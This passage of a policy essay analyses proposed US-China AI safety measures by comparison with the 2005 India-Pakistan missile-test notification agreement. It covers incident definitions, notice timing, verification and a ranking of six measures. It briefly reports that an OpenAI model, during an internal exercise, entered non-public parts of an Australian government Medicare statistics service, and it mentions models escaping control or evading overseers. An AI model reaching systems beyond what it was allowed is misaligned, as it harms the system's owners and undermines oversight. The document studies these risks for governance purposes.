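The Stimson Center held its first workshops on South Asia 14 years before the missile agreement of October 2005. If the AI dialogues took as long, counting from the first meeting of the Brookings and Tsinghua teams in October 2019, their agreement would come in 2033.

Most forecasts of the danger cover much shorter periods. The London scientists' warning about cyberattacks extended only one year ahead. In Plan A, a scenario Kimmel considers "wide-eyed", the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Even the less ambitious mix of technical channels and political oversight that Asia Society expects would take at least one to two years to emerge.

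The comparison is a little unfair to India and Pakistan, because they spent most of the 14 years waiting. They signed only 16 months after India handed over a draft in June 2004. Officials can write a short agreement quickly when leaders want one, but agreeing on what words mean takes longer, as the American and Chinese nuclear strategists found.

That kind of delay is a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear strategy, because a definition of a warhead written in 2004 still applied in 2009. AI was already close to the scientists' red line on cyberattacks 25 months after they drew it. A definition that names particular abilities may be out of date before officials sign it. One that names the harm done, such as a hospital losing power, would last longer, so experts have good reason to start with harms when they draft anything for governments.

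### The missile agreement rewritten for AI

A government could tell its rival about an AI accident after it happened, or announce a large training run in advance, which is closer to what India and Pakistan do with missile tests under their 2005 agreement. The comparison below takes the main clauses of that agreement in turn.

| Clause | Missile test | AI incident | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
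| Trigger | A ballistic missile test | Serious harm, or a near miss | Computing power above an agreed level |
| Timing | At least three days before | Hours after | Before training, or when tests find a danger |
| Channel | Foreign ministries | Foreign ministries with technical agencies | The same |
| Means of checking | Radar and satellites | The victim's own records, at times | None from outside |

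An AI incident is much harder to define than a ballistic missile test. Elmgren and Koh propose defining it as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This leaves out slow problems such as a gradual loss of accuracy. *Incident reporting*, another set of proposals for the two countries, includes a more measurable trigger, the disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour.

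In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's records had been exposed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This would probably fall outside Elmgren and Koh's definition, because nobody's life or property was in danger. But if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, Beijing might well have taken it for American espionage. A channel meant to prevent misunderstandings should cover intrusions that do little damage but look hostile.

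Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to shared dangers and exclude attacks that one side attributes to the other's government. This makes the channel easier to accept but repeats a weakness of the 2005 agreement, which leaves out cruise missiles and accidental launches. The accident that the Thailand group rehearsed, in which an AI weapon killed a foreign pilot, might fall outside a civilian channel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would close some of the gap with separate civilian and military subgroups. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea. The model is reasonable, but China cancelled those meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because military ones are more exposed to political shocks.

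Pakistan can announce a missile test three days ahead because it plans the test. Accidents are not planned, so the useful limit on an incident report is how long after the event it may come. *Incident reporting* suggests 48 hours. That is too slow for a first call, as India's two-day silence after its accidental missile launch in 2022 showed. A brief warning within a few hours would be more useful, followed within 48 hours by the fuller summary that *Incident reporting* describes, which covers the nature of the failure, its impact and whether the developer has contained it. Elmgren and Koh report that a call on the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries takes 48 hours' notice to set up, so the link could not carry even the first warning in time.

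For a training run, the difficulty is deciding what to announce and when. An order by President Biden required American developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences, until Trump rescinded it. Computing power is easy to count, but chip controls have led Chinese researchers to do more with less of it. A fixed threshold would therefore catch American runs first, and Washington would send more notices than it received. The other side would also learn little from a notice on the first day of training, since the developer does not yet know what the model will be able to do. A notice at release would fail too, because a company may withhold its most dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The best moment is probably when tests find a dangerous ability, but no government will want to send a notice that reveals a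 national advantage.

The clause creating the channel is the easiest to write. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the United States with CAISI's support, and that China's foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration. The State Department already runs the US side of the nuclear risk reduction centres, so it has people who know how to staff such an office. The two governments would also need a reason to use the channel in quiet times. Missile tests provide one, since each gives the foreign ministries practice. Serious AI incidents might be rare, and Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the channel working. EconoTimes reported that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff their new channel.

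### Why silence means less

If India tests a long-range missile without warning, Pakistan can find out from its own sensors or from others who saw the launch. Each government therefore knows roughly how well the other is keeping its commitment to give notice of tests. Governments can't detect an AI training run this way, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

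An invented example illustrates the difference this makes. Suppose that in any month there is a 10 per cent chance of an event the other side ought to announce. If a country's sensors catch 95 per cent of such events and detect nothing that month, the chance that one has happened falls to about 0.6 per cent. If the country has no sensors and its rival notices and reports only half of its own incidents, a month of silence lowers the chance only to about 5 per cent, which is not low enough for the country to relax.

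This can happen even if the rival is honest. Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has a developed system for collecting reports of domestic AI incidents. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a threshold works only if someone has the data to see that an event has crossed it. American officials may be silent because a company has not told them about an incident or has not noticed it.

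Incidents that reach the other country are easier to check. If an American model broke into Chinese power companies, Chinese engineers could compare the American notice with their own network records. This is probably the strongest argument for incident notices over training notices, since the recipient can check them in the cases most likely to cause a crisis. But a government that had ordered the attack could also send a notice and blame a malfunction. Khan recalled Indian and Pakistani officers using hotlines to deceive each other. A notice would be more believable from a government that had already shown how it tests its models and had reported smaller accidents that embarrassed it.

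### What rivals can safely teach each other

Some safety methods can also help a rival build better models. In training with human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to steer it. Guest and Williams explain that this reduces some risks but also gives customers, or an army, a more obedient tool. Research on how models work internally also seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

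Guest and Williams list subjects that should carry little of this risk. Experts can compare how companies assess a model before release, how regulators have fared and what counts as a red line. On the technical side, they can discuss how to keep AI systems safe when they interact, stop a system from seeking influence and detect unusual behaviour. Guest and Williams also think experts can share details of tests for abilities that would help an AI system evade its overseers. For borderline cases, Sheehan suggests as a rough rule that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a method that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. In practice nobody can measure either percentage so precisely, and a laboratory that wanted to publish would be tempted to overstate the safety gain.

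Siddiqui and colleagues asked which subjects both countries already care about. They compared 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese, and coded 430 passages by risk and by form of regulation.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Poor reliability, lack of transparency to users | Using AI to improve safety, bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias | Testing models, outside audits, registration |
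| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure, risk assessments, limits on data or computing |

Agreement was strongest on ordinary product quality. It was weakest on the measures a notification agreement would need, including disclosure, which is the substance of any incident notice, and limits on computing, the usual way to restrict training. Chinese and American documents overlapped moderately on dangerous capabilities but treated them differently. A Chinese state institute tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed the subject as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. In American documents, the question was whether a model would make a weapon easier to build than an internet search would. Chinese documents also contained much less about models copying themselves or escaping control.

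The study is better evidence of officials' earlier positions than of their current ones, because its documents date from April 2024 or earlier. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the executive order that Trump later rescinded. China has since paid more attention to loss of control, and the US government now worries more about cyberattacks. The method also has a weakness: two researchers judged each degree of overlap by discussion, without formally testing how often coders agreed.

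### The case for safety in parallel, and its critics

Given this distrust, Sheehan concludes that the two countries probably cannot make binding agreements now, so each should reduce the dangers of its own AI in its own interest while the two share testing methods and explain their rules. The purpose of talking is to learn whether the other side understands a danger. Sheehan argues that this soon becomes clear in a serious technical discussion, even when neither side believes the other's promises.

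Detailed questions about how to test for an ability are a good check on cheap talk, because a delegation that has never run such tests will struggle to answer them. But experts can still hide what they know, as some American delegates suspected their Chinese counterparts of doing in Geneva. Americans can therefore learn much more from a fluent Chinese answer than from a vague one.

MacCarthy and Schonander support Sheehan's approach and report two rival views. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo wants agreed red lines as well as a crisis mechanism. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that such steps need a minimum of trust, which only a gradual exchange can restore. The hawks Kimmel describes object instead that long talks suit Beijing because they postpone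 any change.

The disagreement is largely about whether a country benefits from safety work even if its rival does none. Testing a model for software weaknesses protects a country's own banks and hospitals, so a government has reason to do it whatever its rival does, and parallel action is enough. But a country that slows down alone to understand a model that may escape control may lose its lead. Neither government therefore has much reason to move first, and sharing methods doesn't change that. Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. McGuire is probably right about what the most serious danger would require, but so far neither government has shown that it would accept those measures.

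### Candidate measures, ranked by fit

Below are the six measures most often proposed for the two countries, ranked by how well each fits the nine conditions. The order would be different if they were ranked by how much danger each removes.

| Rank | Measure | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared definitions | Cheap, and nobody has to verify them | They go out of date |
| 2 | Exchange of testing methods | The recipient can try them out | Some tests are secret |
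| 3 | Human control of nuclear use | Both leaders accept it, and the state owns the weapons | Outsiders cannot check it |
| 4 | Incident reports | Both sides want warning | Silence proves little |
| 5 | Hotline | Both governments have agreed to one | Nobody may answer |
| 6 | Limits on training | They would address the race itself | Checking, company control, the American lead and time |

Shared definitions come first because unofficial experts can do nearly all of the work of drafting them. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary provides a method, and Godek and Elmgren put common definitions of AI risks and incidents first among their proposed dialogue's tasks. Experts could test a draft definition by asking each side separately which of twenty real incidents, such as the one in Australia, it would report. If the answers differed, the definition would need more work.

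Testing methods are nearly as good a fit, because the recipient can check them, and Bessent has said he expects the official dialogue to cover them. Most of the obstacles are on the American side. Much of the best work on nuclear and cyber risks is secret, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Experts outside government could start with methods that are already public.

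A follow-up to the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons would suit governments in most respects. It would involve no companies or transfer of technology, and Kimmel's former officials thought the subject feasible. The problem is verifying compliance, because outsiders cannot see how a computer contributes to a president's decision. The commitment may last anyway, since each government would want human control even if the other cheated.

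Incident reports rank above a hotline because they can become routine. A hotline may stay unused for years and then depend on one official's decision to answer during a crisis, when Chinese officials have tended not to. They did not answer American calls after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A technical office that exchanges small reports every month would have a better chance of staying open, though Beijing has suspended routine talks as well.

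Limits on training meet the conditions for success least well. They would take away part of the leading country's advantage, bind private companies that no treaty partner can monitor, and require inspections of a kind that Kimmel says China is hesitant to accept. No Track II dialogue can remove these obstacles, but experts could work on verification, for instance by designing ways to confirm how much computing a data centre has used without revealing what it computed. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that the two governments will publish a common definition of a reportable AI incident before Trump leaves office, and at most a one-in-twenty chance that they will agree by then on a training limit that either could verify.
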